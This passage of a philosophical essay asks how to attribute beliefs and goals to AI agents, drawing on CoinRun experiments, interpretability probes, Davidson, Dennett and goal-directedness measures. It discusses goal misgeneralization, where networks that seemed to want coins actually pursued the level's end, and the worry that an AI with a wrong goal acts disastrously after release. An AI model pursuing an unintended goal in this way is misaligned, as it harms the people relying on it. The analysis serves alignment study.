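Okcu and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what its moves do, since they calculate the result of each move from the real rules of the grid. They use the agent's true position when they estimate its values, but treat it as unsure of its position when they calculate the gap. If the agent thought that "left" would take it right, the method would attribute to it a preference for the wrong squares. Because the formula compares only the states one move ahead, it also can't show whether an agent values the squares near a key because it wants the key or to get through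 the door.

A control experiment shows why it is risky to read desires directly from activations. Training the value model on the best possible moves instead of the agent's own raised its accuracy on a related set of grids from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore carry plenty of information about the best route to the goal, but the agent doesn't reliably act on it. An interpreter who mistook this information for a desire would overestimate how strongly the agent pursues the goal.

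Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its immediate surroundings at different points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. Most changes of move therefore did not come from correcting a mistake about nearby walls, the key or the door. The model may have improved or worsened its plan, or changed a belief the researchers did not ask about.

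### Assumptions that remain

Internal evidence can still rule out attributions that behaviour leaves open. Suppose researchers find a record of the coin's position inside a CoinRun network, and the network changes course whenever they alter that record. They can then reject the explanation that it has learned only which move goes with which image. If the record is accurate and the network still runs past the coin, they can also rule out that it doesn't know where the coin is, though it might still not know that the game rewards coins.

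Looking inside also means the interpreter no longer has to assume that the network is right about the question in dispute. She can train a probe on easy questions, where the network is very unlikely to be wrong, and then use it on the disputed one. She still has to assume that the network represents both kinds of question in the same way, and that a fairly simple probe can read those representations.

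She can't reduce the assumption about rationality in the same way. Chalmers thinks that an AI system with beliefs and desires must at least roughly do what it believes will bring about what it desires, because this is plausibly part of having beliefs and desires. There are also no clear cases of desire on which to train a probe. Researchers could try to create some by training networks to pursue chosen goals, but Langosco and colleagues rewarded the CoinRun networks only for reaching coins, and it is still unclear whether those networks want coins.

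## Whether there is a fact about which attribution is correct

It is unclear whether the CoinRun networks want coins. This could be because there is a right answer that we cannot find out, because several answers are equally right, or because no answer is right. An engineer has reason to look for better evidence only if there is something left to discover.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, arranges philosophers by how real they think beliefs are. Jerry Fodor is at one end, holding that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". On this view, there is a fact about what someone believes even if the person's behaviour never reveals it. Armstrong and Mindermann also write as if each person had a true reward function that observers can fail to identify. Paul Churchland is at the other end. He denies that beliefs exist and expects neuroscience to replace talk of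 them with something better. Quine's indeterminacy of translation is a similar view about meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought only people's dispositions to assent and dissent could make a translation correct, and these fit several incompatible translations.

Davidson and Dennett think that several attributions can be equally right and that beliefs are nevertheless real. This needs explaining, because two contradictory attributions can't both be true. An interpretationist of the kind Byrne describes can say it is indeterminate which one is correct. Davidson instead tried to show that the contradiction is only apparent.

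### Fahrenheit and Celsius

In *What is Present to the Mind?* (1989), Davidson used temperature, as he had earlier used grams and ounces, to argue that rival interpretations can be equally correct. One person's sentences can record another person's thoughts in many ways, just as numbers can record the relations between temperatures in many ways. Water, for example, freezes at both 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, points out that there is still a fact about how warm the water is, even though there is no fact about which scale is correct.

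Davidson also applied the idea to utilities. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 describe how much someone values three options, so do −17, −2 and 13. Multiplying each number in the first set by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second set. On both scales, the middle option is halfway between the other two.

The comparison with measurement works if a rule converts each attribution into the other without loss, and both then give the same answer to every question about the agent. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) distinguishes indeterminacy about what words refer to from indeterminacy about whether sentences are true, and examines whether each has a parallel in measurement. Two of Davidson's examples suggest that only indeterminacy about reference does.

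In one example, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome. Another takes it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and takes "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Both count the same sentences as true, so either interpretation can be converted into the other without loss. In the other example, a speaker calls emeralds "blue". Davidson thought an interpreter could say either that she means green or that she is wrong about their colour. Only the second interpretation attributes a mistake to her, as with the speaker who may have mistaken a grey dog for a wolf, so the two interpretations are not different scales for the same facts.

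Tim Crane objected that a belief that there is no beer and a desire for some beer are different states, whereas 2.2 pounds and 1 kilogram are the same weight. Rogonyan (2016), in *Measuring the Mental*, replies that the comparison with weights is about two descriptions of one state, and Crane's example has two states. This is a fair answer, but it means we have to know whether two attributions describe the same state before we can use the comparison, so we can't use it to find out.

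### The same behaviour and different satisfaction

An agent that wants coins and plans well behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid coins but consistently chooses actions that defeat that aim. We can convert either description into the other by reversing the sign of the reward and adjusting the planner, so they might seem to be two scales for the same thing. Similarly, a thermometer numbered backwards, with 100 for freezing and 0 for boiling, would work just as well if everyone knew that lower numbers meant hotter water.

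If the reversed description is only a notation in which low numbers mark what the agent wants, the two descriptions are equivalent. But if "wants" means the same in both, they differ about whether a coin would satisfy the agent. Davidson and Lewis could then reject the reversed description, because they think an agent must mostly act in ways that serve its desires. This requirement is less useful for choosing between descriptions that both make the agent fairly rational.

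In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why such cases matter by comparing them with a joke theory of physics. In this theory, tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. When two theories give every observation the same probability, no observation can change their relative probability:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, given theory A) / P(observation, given theory B) = old odds × 1

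A theory that angels move objects exactly as general relativity predicts can't be distinguished from general relativity by observation. If general relativity was a million times more probable at the start, it always will be. The choice between them makes no practical difference, since an engineer could use either theory to launch a satellite. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI system that tries to satisfy one may act very differently from a system that tries to satisfy the other.

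A comment on Armstrong's post describes a man who drinks coffee every morning. An assistant might conclude that he would rather not, and that his habit is a weakness it should help him overcome. The man has never tried heroin, but if he did, he would act as if he wanted more. By similar reasoning, the assistant might conclude that he wants heroin and is mistaken to avoid it. Each conclusion fits everything he does, given a suitable account of his irrationality.

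So the temperature comparison fails for attributions that disagree about what would satisfy the agent. But Armstrong assumes that one set of preferences is correct, and his argument doesn't prove it. Someone could accept that the assistant's choice matters a great deal and still deny that anything about the man makes one choice correct. Facts about how the man's brain produces his behaviour might favour one account, as reading Alice's program would in the poker example. Lewis lets his interpreter use such facts but Davidson does not, so they could disagree about whether the accounts are tied at all.

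### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett thinks the temperature comparison makes indeterminacy look too harmless. His alternative starts from pictures made of ten rows of ninety black and white dots. In each row, a program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars, then added different amounts of random noise to the pictures.

Listing every dot in one of Dennett's pictures of bars takes 900 bits. For a picture with little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. For the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this method saves no bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

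Dennett argues that beliefs and desires are real in this sense because they make prediction so much easier. He imagines a chess computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or she could just work out which move would be best. Dennett uses the same point against Richard Rorty, who holds that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Astrologers also see patterns, but theirs don't predict events well enough for anyone to have got rich by betting on them.

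But more than one pattern can be real. Suppose Brown and Jones both interpret Ella, and each makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about her. They agree and are right 84 times, and they agree and are wrong 4 times. They disagree 12 times, and each is right in six of those cases. Each is therefore right 90 times out of 100 and dismisses his own failures as noise. Dennett says that if neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his interpretation, no deeper fact makes one of them right, even though they might disagree about something as serious as whether Ella will kill herself.

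This claim is stronger than Davidson's, since the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales never lead to different predictions. But it doesn't make every interpretation acceptable. If someone can defend his view of Ella only by supposing that she mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates, he is probably just wrong.

Dennett admits that a close enough look at Ella's brain would have shown what she was about to do, but he replies that anyone who looks that closely has stopped predicting from beliefs and desires. Looking that closely is easier with a neural network, because an engineer can run a copy and see what it does. This can settle who was right about a particular action, but the engineer may still have two equally good summaries of the network's goals.

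### Why a pattern should continue

Engineers mostly want to know a system's goals so that they can predict what it will do in new situations. A common worry is that an advanced AI system will do something new and disastrous after its release because it has the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means that an observer can predict the system's behaviour by attributing the goal to it, then the wrong goal is an incomplete explanation of the disaster. The attribution may have worked in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved a disaster, so we still need a reason to expect it to work in a new one.

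In CoinRun's training levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to get to the right-hand end" summarised the networks' behaviour equally well, so by Dennett's test both patterns were real. When the researchers moved the coins, only the second pattern continued.

A defender of Dennett can require that a correct attribution also predict behaviour in new situations. We can then say that the networks never wanted coins, even while they were collecting them. But an engineer still can't tell in advance which attribution will meet this requirement unless she has evidence about how the network works or what its training tends to produce. The medical example with two world models showed that even complete knowledge of the training behaviour may not be enough. Dennett's account may still be right about what we *mean* when we call something an agent.

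Dennett thinks selection preserves such patterns because systems that reason well do better than those that don't. Training could preserve patterns in a network for the same reason, but only those that affected the network's performance during training.

The difficulty is clearer in another of his examples, where he produced similar bars by a second process that started with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly sharpened the edges. He says it can be rational to ignore how the bars arose and use the simplest description. That is sensible for summarising a finished picture, but anyone betting on the next picture would want to know which process was at work, because the second more often puts an edge slightly out of place.

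### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. By its definition, a system is more goal-directed towards a utility function the better we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is optimising that function.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to the left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and moves one way. Because a mouse might want cheese and sometimes slip, the researchers consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids adding further assumptions about the mouse. They then choose the level that best predicts what the mouse does:

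score = average of [log P(move, on the best such hypothesis) − log P(move, at random)]

If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best hypothesis gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability (natural log) is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores log 0.5 = −0.69.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
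|---|---|
| 100% | 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 |
| 80% | −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 |
| 50% | −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0 |
| 0% | 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 |

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, which is an advantage because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Reversing their sign doesn't change it either, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the highest possible score for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance. This would give the natural result for the mouse, but it assumes that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, so the bungler at the two doors, which dislikes food and reliably walks up to it, would count as wanting food.

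### The missing cheese and the size of a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score for goal-directedness can be objective. They first consider a mouse that wants cheese after the cheese has been removed. Every route is then equally good for the mouse, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering at random. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

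MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, so a mouse with no cheese in its cage scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest score available, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is goal-directed rather than random, and a mouse in an empty cage gives no evidence either way. It may still want cheese, and we could find out by putting some in the cage. The score therefore depends on opportunity as well as desire, which is a limitation of the measure but no reason to doubt that mice have goals.

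The same is true of their example with two mice, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable, but a quantity can exist even if nobody can calculate it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether researchers could find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. That conclusion is too strong, because a network's weights determine how it responds to every input. If the two groups responded differently, the weights contained the difference and the probes missed it. Sorting points into two classes is also a doubtful example of having a goal.

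Their objection about how finely we describe goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can add another condition to any goal and ask whether the agent's goal includes it. This problem concerns goals themselves, because a better measure wouldn't tell us which of these descriptions to test.

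Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system, though they accept that such scores may be useful in practice. Their title overstates this conclusion. The observer chooses which goals to test and how to describe the mouse's options, but anyone who then does the calculation correctly will get 0.19.

Experiments can also settle many questions about how to describe a goal. For example, we can offer the mouse bread, or cheese that it can eat only later. When experiments can't decide between two descriptions, Lewis's later work suggests another criterion. He held that, other things being equal, a word refers to the more natural of two properties, so "green" means green and not "green until a certain date and blue afterwards". An interpreter could likewise prefer "cheese" to "cheese until next Tuesday" as a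 description of the mouse's goal. It is less clear that "coin" is more natural than "coin beside a wall" for a network that has only ever found coins beside walls.

Some differences between descriptions may not need settling. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun permeable, they could distinguish wanting to reach the wall from wanting to go right, at least if the network's beliefs were accurate. No level could distinguish wanting to go right from wanting to get further from the left-hand edge. But the same events would satisfy both desires, so we can convert one description into the other without loss, as we can with Fahrenheit and Celsius. We can't do this with wanting to go right and wanting the coin, because a coin halfway along the level would satisfy only the desire for the coin.
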